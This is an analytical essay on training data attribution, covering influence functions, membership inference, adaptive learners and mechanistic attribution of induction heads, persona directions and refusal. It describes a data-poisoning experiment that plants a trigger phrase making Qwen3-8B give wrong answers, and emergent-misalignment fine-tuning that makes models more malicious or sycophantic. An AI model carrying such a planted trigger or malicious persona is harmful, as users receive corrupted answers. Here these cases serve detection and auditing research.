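In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) in effect ran a very large randomised trial to test the theory that networks must memorise rare training examples to do well on rare test cases. They define a training example's influence on a test case as its leave-one-out effect on the probability, over the randomness of training, that the model labels the test case correctly.

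For a dataset of 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1, estimating this directly takes millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang instead draw $t$ random subsets, each with $m$ of the $n$ examples, and train one model on each. The estimated influence of example $i$ is then

$$\Pr[\text{correct} \mid i \text{ in the subset}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid i \text{ not in the subset}],$$

where the probabilities are simply success rates among the $t$ models. Every model is a treated case for the examples it saw and a control for all the others, so the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the dataset. Because chance decides which subsets contain $i$, the models with and without it have, on average, the same mix of other examples.

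Random subsets make the experiment feasible, but they change the effect it estimates. For the labels 1, 2 and 9 with subsets of two, the models trained with the 9 output 5 and 5.5, and the one trained without it outputs 1.5. The difference between the two groups' averages is 3.75, which is the average gain from adding the 9 to one other label rather than the leave-one-out effect of 2.5.

Feldman and Zhang chose $m = 0.7n$, as a compromise between staying close to the full dataset and having enough models without each example. They prove that the expected squared error is at most

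$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2},$$

where $p$ is the smaller of $m/n$ and $1 - m/n$. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, they trained 4,000 models. With $p = 0.3$ the bound comes to about 0.0012, or a typical error of no more than 0.035 in a success rate. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, they trained 2,000 models, for a typical error of up to 0.049.

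Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which the network had memorised the training image and that image raised the success rate on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. ImageNet yielded 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had an effect that large. In most pairs, the two images visibly resembled each other. Selecting the largest of so many estimates also selects some that are large by chance, and partly to gauge this, they repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with other architectures. The resulting sets of pairs correlated strongly.

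Datamodels rest on the same kind of experiment. If each example entered the training set independently, its weight in an unpenalised linear regression would converge on the same difference between two averages. Ilyas and colleagues use fixed-size subsets and a penalty, so their weights approximate that difference. They therefore claim to estimate the causal effect of removing images, averaged over a class of models. They found that, for half the test images in CIFAR-10, models misclassify the test image after the removal of fewer than 200 well-chosen training images, 0.4 per cent of the total, or the mislabelling of 35.

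In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026) explain how clinical trials correspond to a related problem, guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Including the record is the treatment, and a score such as the model's negative loss on the record is the outcome. Training a new model for each record, and deciding by coin toss whether to include that record, is a randomised controlled trial.

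One of their experiments shows the risk of comparing used and unused data without random assignment. They fine-tuned a small language model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration, then used the model's loss to distinguish these titles from unused ones. They measured success by the probability that a used title scores better than an unused one, which is 0.5 by chance. This probability was above 0.95 when the unused titles came from the second Trump administration, but about 0.6 when they came from the Biden administration. Most of the apparent memorisation was therefore a difference in wording between the two administrations. Comparing models that happened to train on a source with models that happened not to carries the same risk.

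### Three choices that fix an influence

A randomised trial needs a definite treatment and a definite outcome. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that influence has no definite value until someone makes three choices. One is a behaviour $B$, the number to explain, such as the loss on a test case. Another is an intervention $\mathcal{P}$ on the training example, such as removing it or giving it more weight. The third is a counterfactual training process $\mathcal{T}$, which turns the intervention into a new model. For a query $q$ and training example $k$, the influence is

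$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}}) - B(q;\theta_D)\big],$$

where $\theta_D$ is the actual model and $\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}}$ is the one that $\mathcal{T}$ produces after the intervention. The leave-one-out effect combines removal with full retraining. An influence function combines an infinitesimal change of weight with re-optimisation near the current parameters. Some cheaper methods amount to taking a single training step on the example.

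Researchers usually blame approximation error when two methods rank the same examples differently. Li and colleagues wanted to know how much rankings differ when approximation isn't the problem, so they chose a model that allows very accurate calculation, a regularised logistic regression trained on 20,000 clothing images from FashionMNIST. Its loss has a single minimum, and they trained it until the gradient was nearly zero. They then ranked 1,000 training images by their influence on each of 1,000 queries, changing one of the three choices at a time, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

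They compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| | Loss and logit | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of $10^{-5}$ | 0.980 |
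| | Removal and extra weight of $10^{-3}$ | 0.914 |
| | Removal and extra weight of $10^{-1}$ | 0.771 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 |
| | One step and inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 |

The logit is the classifier's raw score for the correct class. The hard margin subtracts the highest score among the other classes, and the soft margin is a smoothed version of it. Loss and logit can disagree because a training image may raise the correct class's score but raise another class's by more, which increases the loss. Loss and soft margin always agree here because each is a strictly monotonic function of the other and there is only one model per intervention. They can disagree when results are averaged over several random runs, because a nonlinear change of scale can reverse the order of two averages. For example, losses of 0 and 2 have a higher average than two losses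 of 0.9, but their square roots have a lower average.

Removing an image and giving it a tiny extra weight produced nearly the same ranking, but the two methods gave opposite signs for the influence of about a fifth of the images. That would happen if one method shifted all the scores by a similar amount, much as the value of an untrained model shifts every Shapley value. Such a shift doesn't matter for finding the most influential images, but it does matter for determining whether an image raised or lowered the output.

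The 0.043 means that the two methods ordered only about 52 per cent of pairs the same way, which is close to chance. But the inverse-Hessian method is a linear approximation with an added stabilising term, so the figure doesn't show that exact retraining and a single step disagree to the same degree. Some disagreement is still expected, because a single step adjusts the parameters for one example alone, whereas in re-optimisation the other examples can counteract that change.

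Li and colleagues repeated the comparisons on CIFAR-10 with a small neural network. The loss and logit rankings correlated at 0.501, and the one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings correlated at 0.058. Removing examples and giving them extra weight now produced practically unrelated rankings (correlations of $-0.052$ and $0.060$ at two weights), although estimation error is harder to rule out in a network.

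These results partly support the population view. A training example has no single influence, and an analyst's choices can reorder the examples almost completely. But the influences in the logistic regression describe one actual model and what specified changes would do to it, without reference to a distribution over datasets. Causal effects commonly depend on such choices; the effect of aspirin, for example, depends on the dose and on whether we measure pain or bleeding. Writing down $B$, $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathcal{T}$ also goes some way towards meeting Bordt and colleagues' demand that any explanation show which question its numbers formalise.

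A second experiment by Li and colleagues tests whether scores computed for a well-chosen behaviour identify real causes. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which paired a trigger phrase in a particular context with a wrong answer. The model then gave the wrong answer to 80.9 per cent of new questions that had both the phrase and the context. They ranked the training examples with TracIn, a method that compares gradients at several checkpoints saved during training. The ranking's average precision at finding the planted examples was 0.481 when the behaviour was the loss on the whole response and 0.872 when it was the logit of the answer, against about 0.1 for a random ranking. Removing the top tenth of the logit-based ranking cut the rate of wrong answers to 5.3 per cent. Removing exactly the 500 planted examples would have cut it to 5.0 per cent.

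That is a causal success by any interventionist standard, but it concerns the joint effect of 500 examples, all of which the experimenters had planted for one purpose.

### Interference between examples

Standard causal inference assumes that one unit's outcome doesn't depend on which other units get the treatment. Vaccine trials can violate this assumption, since one person's vaccination may protect another. Statisticians call this interference, and it is widespread in training data because every example helps shape the same model.

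Documents A and B interfere in this sense because adding A raises the output when B is absent and lowers it when B is present.

How much interference between examples matters depends on what we treat as the unit. In Feldman and Zhang's experiment, and in datamodels, the unit can be a whole training run. The subset used in one run has no effect on the model from another, so the no-interference assumption holds between runs. The effect of one example still depends on which others are in the subset, but this is now an interaction between parts of a treatment, and the score averages over it.

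When training takes too much compute to repeat, researchers may randomise the inclusion of many records in a single run and compare the included records with the excluded ones. The units are then examples that share a model, so the assumption that units do not interfere with one another fails. Even and colleagues describe this design as a randomised trial with interference. They prove that it can still recover the average effect of including a record on the model's loss for that same record, if training is stable enough that replacing one training example barely changes either the expected loss on a fresh case or the loss on the other training examples. With 10,000 randomised records, both changes need to be well below 0.01. They argue that regularised convex problems meet the first requirement and that large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly come close to meeting the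 second.

This only partly solves the problem for attribution. A single run either includes a given record or leaves it out, so it can show how much the model memorises on average but can't give each record its own score. The guarantee also assumes that no example matters much to the rest of the data. The requirement for fresh cases applies only on average, so a stable model could still depend on one training photograph for one odd test photograph, which is the kind of pair Feldman and Zhang looked for.

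### Learners that generate their own data

The discussion so far has assumed that every training example existed before training began, but many systems collect data as they learn. A recommender learns from clicks on the items it displayed, and reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) shows that for such learners, the question "what if this example had been absent?" is ambiguous. *Replay* cancels the learner's update on the example but keeps the later data it actually received. *Recollection* cancels the update and lets the altered learner gather new data. With a fixed dataset the two are equivalent, because the learner can't affect what data comes next.

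The choice can reverse the sign of an effect. In Rege's example, a learner repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms (a bandit), pulling arm 1 with probability $p$ and arm 0 otherwise. A payout from arm 1 raises the log-odds of $p$ by $\eta/p$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and a payout from arm 0 lowers them by $\eta/(1-p)$. The log-odds stay the same when a pull pays nothing. Dividing by the probability of the pull gives more weight to payouts from rarely chosen arms.

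Suppose $p$ starts at 1/4, and in the first round the learner pulls arm 1 and wins. Rege sets the first learning rate so that $p$ rises to 1/2. To calculate how this win affects $p$ after a second round, let the second learning rate be 2, and suppose arm 1 always wins and arm 0 wins 95 per cent of the time.

| Second round | Chance with the first update | Chance without it | Final $p$ with the first update | Final $p$ without it |
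|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Arm 0 pays | 0.475 | 0.713 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Arm 0 doesn't pay | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

With the first update, the final $p$ averages 0.512. Replay cancels the update but leaves the probabilities of the second-round results unchanged, which gives an average of 0.516. By that measure, the win slightly lowered the learner's preference for arm 1, because a learner still at $p = 1/4$ gets a bigger boost from an arm 1 payout. But a learner at 1/4 would have pulled arm 1 only half as often. Recollection accounts for this and gives an average of 0.275, so the win raised the final $p$ by about 0.24.

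Rege proves the reversal for small changes in the weight of the first update, whenever the second learning rate exceeds 1 and arm 0 pays nearly always. (His informal account of the result has the learner receiving a reward of zero, which can't be right for this learner, because a zero reward produces no update to cancel.)

In general, the effect under recollection is the average effect under replay plus a correction:

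$$I^{\mathrm{int}} = \mathbb{E}[I^{\mathrm{rep}}] + \sum_c \dot{Q}(c)\,F(c).$$

Here $c$ runs over the possible sequences of later data, $F(c)$ is the final outcome after that sequence, and $\dot{Q}(c)$ is the rate at which the sequence's probability changes with the weight of the original update.

Rege shows that engineers can't in general get the correction from logs without running the system again. He imagines a learner whose state $\theta$ is 0 before the second round, and an environment that then produces the final outcome, which is 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$ and 0 otherwise. Here $\gamma$ is a property of the environment and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Since $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, the logged outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever $\gamma$ is. But changing the weight of the earlier update by $\varepsilon$ moves $\theta$ to $\varepsilon$, and the resulting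 influence is $\gamma/4$. Environments with $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$ therefore produce identically distributed logs and opposite influences. Even knowing what replay would give for every possible log doesn't help, because the results are the same for both environments.

Logs are enough under the following conditions. The learner must affect its later data only through its own actions. The engineer must know the update rule and the learner's action probabilities, and must be able to evaluate the final outcome from the logged process. Everything the altered learner might do must also have had some chance of appearing in the logs. The engineer can then weight each logged sequence by its probability under the altered learner divided by its probability under the original learner. In the slot-machine example, arm 1 gets a weight of $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$ and arm 0 gets $0.75/0.5 = 1.5$. Multiplying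 the first column of chances by these weights gives the second column, and hence the 0.275.

A language model trained on a fixed list of automatically graded problems plausibly meets the main condition. One trained through conversations with people probably doesn't, because people ask different questions when the model's answers change, and nobody knows exactly how their questions will change. The issue matters less when the learning rate is small. Rege proves that if the learner's action probabilities also stay away from 0 and 1, the gap between replay and recollection shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

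### Whether the dependence is causal at all

Buijsman's more basic objection is that a machine-learning system isn't the kind of thing that has causes and effects. The system approximates a mathematical function. It is also software, and on the accounts he favours, a program is an abstract specification, distinct from the copies that computers run. Electrical events in a chip cause other electrical events, while the function's output merely depends on its input, as a sum depends on its terms. He concludes that explanations of machine learning should resemble explanations in mathematics, which involve dependence without causation.

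Buijsman extends this to training. His example is a face-recognition system that works less well on people with dark skin because its training set contained few of them. The system's accuracy depends on the composition of the data, and an engineer can confirm this by adding photographs and retraining. In his view, retraining is a causal process that helps us discover a non-causal dependence.

He has a point about the learner that stores a mean. It would be odd to say that the 9 *causes* the mean of 1, 2 and 9 to be 4. If "the model" refers to what the algorithm yields for a given list of labels, the leave-one-out effect of 2.5 is a piece of arithmetic.

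People who ask for attributions, though, usually have in mind a particular model produced by a particular training run. Suppose a faulty disk loses the 9 during that run, so the model answers 1.5 instead of the 4 that the specification yields. To explain the 1.5 we have to mention the disk, and that is an ordinary causal explanation. Buijsman says that a system and its implementation agree only when there are no bugs or malfunctions, and he takes this as a reason to distinguish them. If we do, explaining a model's output by its training run is causal explanation.

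His account of direction supports the same conclusion. Someone who knew the starting weights, the training procedure and the finished model exactly could expect to work out the training data, so the mathematical dependence runs both ways. Yet we explain models by their training data, never the other way round. Buijsman explains this asymmetry by arguing that any implementation needs the dataset before it can optimise and has to optimise before it can process an input, which is an order of events in time. The purely mathematical reading is even harder to sustain for learners that gather their own data, because part of the process that produces the model takes place in slot machines or in people.

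So the objection applies to the algorithm but not, as far as I can see from the argument itself, to the run.

Even where it does apply, it changes little for the scores. Buijsman finds that Woodward's four conditions still make sense without the word "cause", and he keeps the counterfactuals. He also distinguishes the question of why a system gives a particular output for a particular input from the question of why it approximates one function rather than another. In his account, training data help to answer only the second question.

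## The view that scores can trace the origins of internal mechanisms

Both views so far attribute a model's output to its training data, but an influence function can be computed for any number that changes smoothly with the parameters, including one that describes a part inside the network. On a third view, computing scores for internal parts lets attribution support claims about mechanisms. If researchers already know what a part does and use scores to identify which training examples produced it, the two findings together link the training data to the output through that part.

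Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, make the fullest case for this view. They complain that most research on mechanisms describes what a circuit (a group of internal parts that work together) computes in the finished model, but not why training produced it. They want what we earlier called a developmental explanation of the mechanism. To judge how much the scores contribute to such an explanation, we have to separate what the scores show from what researchers already knew about the mechanism and what they learned by retraining.

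### From layers to attention heads

The approach grew out of work on outputs. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, computed influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. To make this affordable, they approximated the Hessian with a separate block for each layer and ignored curvature that links one layer to another. The score then splits into a sum with one term per layer:

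$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \nabla_k f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H_k^{-1}\,\nabla_k \ell(z_i;\hat\theta).$$

Here $\nabla_k$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters of layer $k$, and $H_k$ is that layer's block of the Hessian. Each term estimates how much the training example affects the output through that layer.

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread roughly evenly across the layers on average, but that the highest-ranked documents differed from layer to layer. Documents that ranked highly for the lowest and highest layers tended to share wording with the text under study, while those for the middle layers more often shared its theme. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), presents it alongside mechanistic interpretability, which takes a bottom-up approach.

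A layer is still a coarse target because it contains many parts with different functions. Chen and colleagues therefore chose parts whose functions other researchers had already worked out, the most important being the induction head.

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives the current and earlier positions weights that sum to 1, then copies information from them in proportion to those weights. Its query and key matrices set the weights, and its value and output matrices determine what the head copies and how that affects the prediction.

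An induction head continues sequences that have occurred earlier in the text. If a story introduces Tamsin Okafor on its first page and "Tamsin" appears again later, the head puts most of its attention weight on the position just after the earlier "Tamsin" and raises the probability of "Okafor". The same rule works for names that never appeared in training. The induction head usually relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information from each position to the next. The position of "Okafor" then contains the information that "Tamsin" came before it, which the induction head can match to the current "Tamsin".

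Olsson and colleagues had described all this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They also proposed that these heads underlie much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what follows. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Olsson and colleagues had also controlled when the heads form by changing the model's architecture. So researchers knew what the heads do, and one way to affect their development, before anyone traced them to particular training examples.

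### Influence on a single head

To score a training example $z$, Chen and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_h f_{\text{probe}}(\hat\theta)^{\top}\,\hat H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_h \ell(z;\hat\theta),$$

where $h$ stands for the parameters of one head and $\hat H_h$ approximates the Hessian for those parameters alone. The function $f_{\text{probe}}$ measures how well the head does its job. For an induction head, they generate sequences in which a block of random tokens repeats. Wherever the current token has occurred before, they look up the token that followed it and measure how much the head's output adds directly to that token's logit. They add up these contributions and average over sequences. Because the tokens are random, memorised phrases are of little help to the head. A positive score means that giving the example more weight should strengthen the copying.

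For a previous-token head, the probe is the average attention weight on the preceding position, and the calculation uses only the query and key matrices.

In Li and colleagues' scheme, the behaviour here is the probe and the intervention is a small change in an example's weight. The counterfactual training process re-optimises only one head and freezes the rest of the network. Real retraining changes the whole network at once, and this difference can matter.

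Suppose the small model from earlier stores its answer as the sum of two numbers, which start at zero and receive identical updates. Trained on the labels 1, 2 and 9, it stores 2 and 2. Retraining without the 9 gives 0.75 and 0.75, so the first number falls by 1.25. If we freeze the second number at 2, the first must fall by 2.5, to $-0.5$, to bring the sum down to 1.5. Studying the first number in isolation therefore doubles the apparent effect of the 9 on it. It also doubles the effects of the 1 and the 2, so the ranking of the three labels stays the same, but the ranking might change in a network whose parts do different jobs.

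Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their score leaves out indirect effects. For example, training data can help an induction head by strengthening the previous-token head that feeds it. Testing whether the scores pick out the right data therefore requires retraining the model.

### Removing and repeating examples in Pythia

Pythia is a family of language models whose training data and settings are public, so researchers can repeat the original training with one change. Chen and colleagues used the four smallest models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. In each, they chose a strong induction head and scored every training sequence from the period in which it formed. For the smallest model, they scored 1,024,000 sequences from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the top 100,000.

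To delete a sequence, they cancelled its contribution to the gradient, so every other sequence stayed in its original batch. To repeat sequences, they inserted extra copies, which in the smallest model meant adding about 98 batches after step 900. As a control, they deleted or inserted the same number of randomly chosen sequences, which matters because extra training of any kind might speed up a head's development.

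The researchers tracked the head with a different measure from the one used for scoring. They used sequences that repeat once and averaged the attention weight that the head puts on the position after the earlier occurrence of the current token. This score rises from around 0.1 and levels off at about 0.4 to 0.5. Deleting the selected sequences delayed or suppressed the rise, and repeating them made it happen earlier. The random controls had little effect. Previous-token heads showed the same pattern.

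The selected sequences affect when the head forms, not whether it forms. Models trained without them eventually reached comparable head scores, and the head continued to develop even when a random 95 per cent of the sequences in the period contributed nothing. Chen and colleagues go further than this evidence supports when they conclude that the selected sequences are necessary and sufficient for the head to develop. They make much the same weaker claim themselves when they call the head's eventual formation a collective property of the training distribution.

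They present these effects as training curves and give exact figures for a further experiment. In that experiment, they had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe the patterns in the 2,000 top-ranked sequences from the smallest model and write programs to generate similar text. This produced about 900 distinct patterns. They then inserted between 10,000 and 100,000 synthetic sequences into each model's training.

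| Model | Source of the patterns | Head score, baseline | Head score, synthetic data added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31M | 14M | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70M | 14M | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160M | 14M | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |
| 160M | 160M | 0.508 | 0.521 | +2.6% |

These gains are modest, about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, except in the last row, where the gain is 0.013. The baseline appears to be ordinary training rather than training with an equal amount of random text, so some of the gain could come from the additional data. The most surprising result is in the last two rows, where patterns from the smallest model improved the largest model more than its own patterns did. This is useful for choosing data with less compute, but it counts against the idea that a score describes the origin of one particular head, since the more useful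 scores came from a different model.

### What LaTeX and XML contribute

The top-ranked sequences were full of repetition. Many were written in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, or XML, a format that wraps data in labelled tags. Others contained program code, database rows or a short string of letters repeated over and over. Chen and colleagues also applied the same scoring to the larger OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but didn't retrain them. The top sequences for these models included lists of near-identical phrases and tables of monthly values.

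Even without attribution scores, researchers could have reached the general conclusion that repetition helps to build induction heads, using knowledge of the mechanism and a retraining experiment on repetitive text. An induction head improves predictions only where text repeats, so repetitive text is the obvious place to look for its origins. Earlier work had also already linked the heads to repeated pairs of tokens.

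The scores do seem to pick out useful documents that a count of short repetitions would miss, however. Chen and colleagues built a stricter control from data with the same repeated two-token and three-token sequences as their selection. The control also accounted for domain and entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. The data selected by score still strengthened the head more than the control did. A simpler score, based only on where the head attends and not on what it copies, also did worse than the full score. A harder test would also match the length of the repetitions, because some of the top XML files repeat strings of hundreds of characters.

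The scores also appear to identify data for a type of mechanism more than for an individual part. In the smallest model, the top 100,000 sequences for one induction head had scores for other induction heads that were about ten times as high as for unrelated heads. Deleting or repeating them affected the other induction heads too. In the 160M model, some induction heads became much weaker after an intervention while others became stronger, as if they had exchanged roles. ("This data built this head" would then be true in one training run and false in another, even though both models end up able to copy.)

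High-scoring sequences were spread evenly over the period rather than concentrated in one unusual batch, which was less expected because induction heads form abruptly. Chen and colleagues replaced those in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-scoring sequences from earlier or later, and the substitutes also worked, outperforming random ones. They conclude that the head develops through steady accumulation and that repetitive data shorten the wait, a conclusion no one could have drawn just from knowing what the finished head does.

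They also use the interventions to argue that induction heads cause in-context learning. They measure in-context learning by how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than over the first 50. Repeating the selected sequences improved this measure and deleting them worsened it, in step with the head score.

Chen and colleagues changed the data, not the head. Repetitive text might improve the head and also improve the use of context by some other route, which would violate Woodward's condition that an intervention act on the outcome only through the supposed cause. They accept that hidden confounders are possible. Switching off the head in a finished model tests what it does more directly, and they ran such a test on an artificial copying task. Setting the head's output to zero lowered the logit of the correct token, and the size of this drop tracked the head score throughout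 training. That experiment supports the mechanistic claim without using an attribution score.

### Attribution to a direction

Researchers have not found a single head for evil or flattery. They have found directions. The activations in a layer form a long list of numbers, and moving them along a certain direction can make a model's answers more malicious or more sycophantic. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use such a direction $v$ as the target of attribution. They apply the influence function to

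$$f_v(\theta) = v^{\top} a(x;\theta),$$

where $a(x;\theta)$ is the layer's activation on a test text $x$. The score estimates how a training example affects the strength of the concept, where an ordinary influence function would estimate its effect on the probability of particular words. Kowal and colleagues wanted to avoid a known weakness of attribution to a single answer, which is that the top-ranked examples often merely share vocabulary with it.

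They illustrated the difference with a malicious answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. They grouped the training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The most influential groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and food under the ordinary influence function, and slavery, conspiracy theories and crime under the concept score.

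Their retraining tests rely on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad data makes it misbehave much more broadly. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets containing political opinions, medical advice, computer code or school mathematics. Half the answers in each dataset were harmful or wrong. They ranked the examples, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, retrained, and had a language model rate the results for evil from 0 to 100.

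Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the rating substantially. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make a model considerably more evil than training on the full dataset. With the insecure code, it raised the rating from about 1 to about 10. Kowal and colleagues report that the concept score separated good data from bad more reliably than the ordinary influence function in all these settings.

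These results show that the ranking finds data that change behaviour, but not that the data change it through the direction, because the outcome was a rating of the retrained models' answers and not the strength of the direction inside them. Chen and colleagues did measure the targeted part after retraining, so their experiment is better evidence about an internal part, though for a much simpler behaviour.

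Much of the useful information in these experiments also came from the directions themselves. They are persona vectors, which other researchers had extracted from descriptions of character traits. Barez and colleagues report that movement along such a vector during fine-tuning correlates strongly with changes in personality. They also report that projecting training data onto the vector can flag examples likely to produce the trait, which does not require estimating the effect of retraining.

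Kowal and colleagues derive these cheaper methods from their own score. They first replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which removes the resistance of the other training examples. Next, they drop the matrix that describes how a parameter change prompted by one text affects activations on another. What remains is the alignment between $v$ and the loss gradient at the layer, and they replace this with a *projection difference*,

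$$v^{\top}\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big],$$

where $y$ is the answer in the training data and $y'$ is the answer the model already gives. The cheapest method, a *vector filter*, keeps only $v^{\top}a(x,y)$. They call these first-order approximations, but they give no bound on the error that each replacement introduces. The vector filter simply measures how strongly a training answer expresses the concept.

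On 1,000 examples, the concept score took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian, while the projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57. Results on the mathematics dataset suggest that the extra time is sometimes worthwhile. There, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, but the concept score still worked. The filter presumably failed because a wrong sum doesn't resemble malicious text, even though training on wrong sums can make a model more malicious.

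The result was the opposite on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, about 2 to 3 per cent of which are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter, which kept the 5 per cent of examples it ranked as safest, gave the best compromise. The model trained on those examples also scored 67, but its evil rating was 0.8. The smaller amount of training may explain part of this improvement, since the evil rating rose with the amount of data. The practical conclusion required the direction but not the influence function.

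### Attribution to a fitted policy

Because a decision may depend on more concepts than the one a direction captures, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) computes attribution scores for a formula that predicts a model's decision from dozens of internal features. Its example is refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model.

They began with 12,288 sparse-autoencoder features from one layer and kept the 75 whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. Let each row of $X$ contain the 75 activations for one prompt, and let $Y$ contain the log-probabilities that the model begins its answers with "I can't". A ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives

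$$W = U^{-1}X^{\top}Y, \qquad U = X^{\top}X + \lambda I,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Habibi and colleagues call the weights $W$ a symbolic policy. For each fine-tuning example, they take a single training step on the actual model and measure the changes $\Delta X$ and $\Delta Y$ that result. Since $UW = X^{\top}Y$, small changes must satisfy $\Delta U\,W + U\,\Delta W \approx \Delta X^{\top}Y + X^{\top}\Delta Y$. Writing $\Delta U$ in terms of $X$ and $\Delta X$ and collecting terms gives

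$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}\big[\Delta X^{\top}(Y - XW) + X^{\top}(\Delta Y - \Delta X\,W)\big],$$

where $Y - XW$ is the part of the log-probabilities that the policy fails to predict.

An example can shift a weight by changing the features or the probability of refusal. The overall score is the inner product of $\Delta W$ and $W$, which is positive when the example reinforces the existing policy.

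The breakdown by feature is more informative than the total. One training example paired a request for a story about murdering a warthog with a refusal. As expected, it made a feature for violent scenes more predictive of refusal. It did the same for a feature that responds to questions about religious and ethnic groups, and made a feature for copyright permissions less predictive.

The weakness is the fitted policy, which predicted whether the model refused with 63.9 to 69.6 per cent accuracy. On the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it scored 69.6 per cent, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.0. The largest positive weight usually belonged to a feature that is negatively correlated with refusal, and Habibi and colleagues think the regression uses it to correct for other weights. They say their scores describe the fitted policy, not the whole model.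 A score can accurately measure how an example shifts $W$ without explaining much about how the model comes to refuse.

They tested the scores by fine-tuning on 200 examples, half refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. They then repeated the training without the examples whose main effects seemed to fall on the wrong features. One version used a numerical rule to remove examples, and the other had people review the flagged ones. The table gives the average probability of the right response on 5,000 prompts, then a language model's verdicts on 200 written answers. Precision is the share of refusals that were warranted, and recall is the share of harmful requests refused.

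| Training data | Average probability of right response | Accuracy, judged answers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.812 | 0.850 | 0.949 | 0.740 |
| All 200 examples | 0.843 | 0.795 | 0.719 | 0.970 |
| Removal by rule | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.727 | 0.960 |
| Removal after human review | 0.867 | 0.840 | 0.774 | 0.960 |

With the numerical rule, the model gave one more correct answer in 200 judged answers than with full fine-tuning. With human review it gave nine more, but it was still slightly less accurate than before fine-tuning because it refused more harmless requests. Habibi and colleagues trained with a single random seed and didn't remove an equal number of examples at random for comparison. Removal also changed the balance between refusals and helpful answers, which could by itself make a model refuse less often. We therefore can't tell from this experiment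 whether the scores, the reviewers or the new balance produced the improvement.

Another of Habibi and colleagues' findings did not depend on attribution. Before scoring any training examples, they could see from the weights that the original model often complies with requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. Among the 50 prompts that activated the relevant feature most strongly, it refused 32.0 per cent, against a baseline of 42.9 per cent.

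### When internal analysis suggests the origin

The studies so far start with a known part or behaviour of a model and look for the training data behind it. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model could instead use internal analysis to suggest where a behaviour came from, then use attribution to check the suggestion. Barez and colleagues favour combining the methods in this kind of way. By their criteria, attribution is not generally a mechanistic method, but it can complement one.

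Internal analysis can now produce suggestions in plain language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, and the descriptions become more informative as it proceeds. They use the method to audit models.

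Suppose such descriptions repeatedly mention customer-service scripts when a model flatters its users. This suggests that the model learned flattery from those scripts. An auditor could check whether such scripts rank highly for the flattering answers, then retrain the model without them. The descriptions alone wouldn't show where the flattery came from, because a model can represent customer service without having learned flattery from it.

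The attribution step tests the internal analysis only if it could contradict it. If the auditor extracts a direction for customer service and scores the training data against it, customer-service scripts will probably score highest even if the flattery came from somewhere else. Scoring the data against the flattering answers avoids this circularity, as does measuring flattery after retraining.

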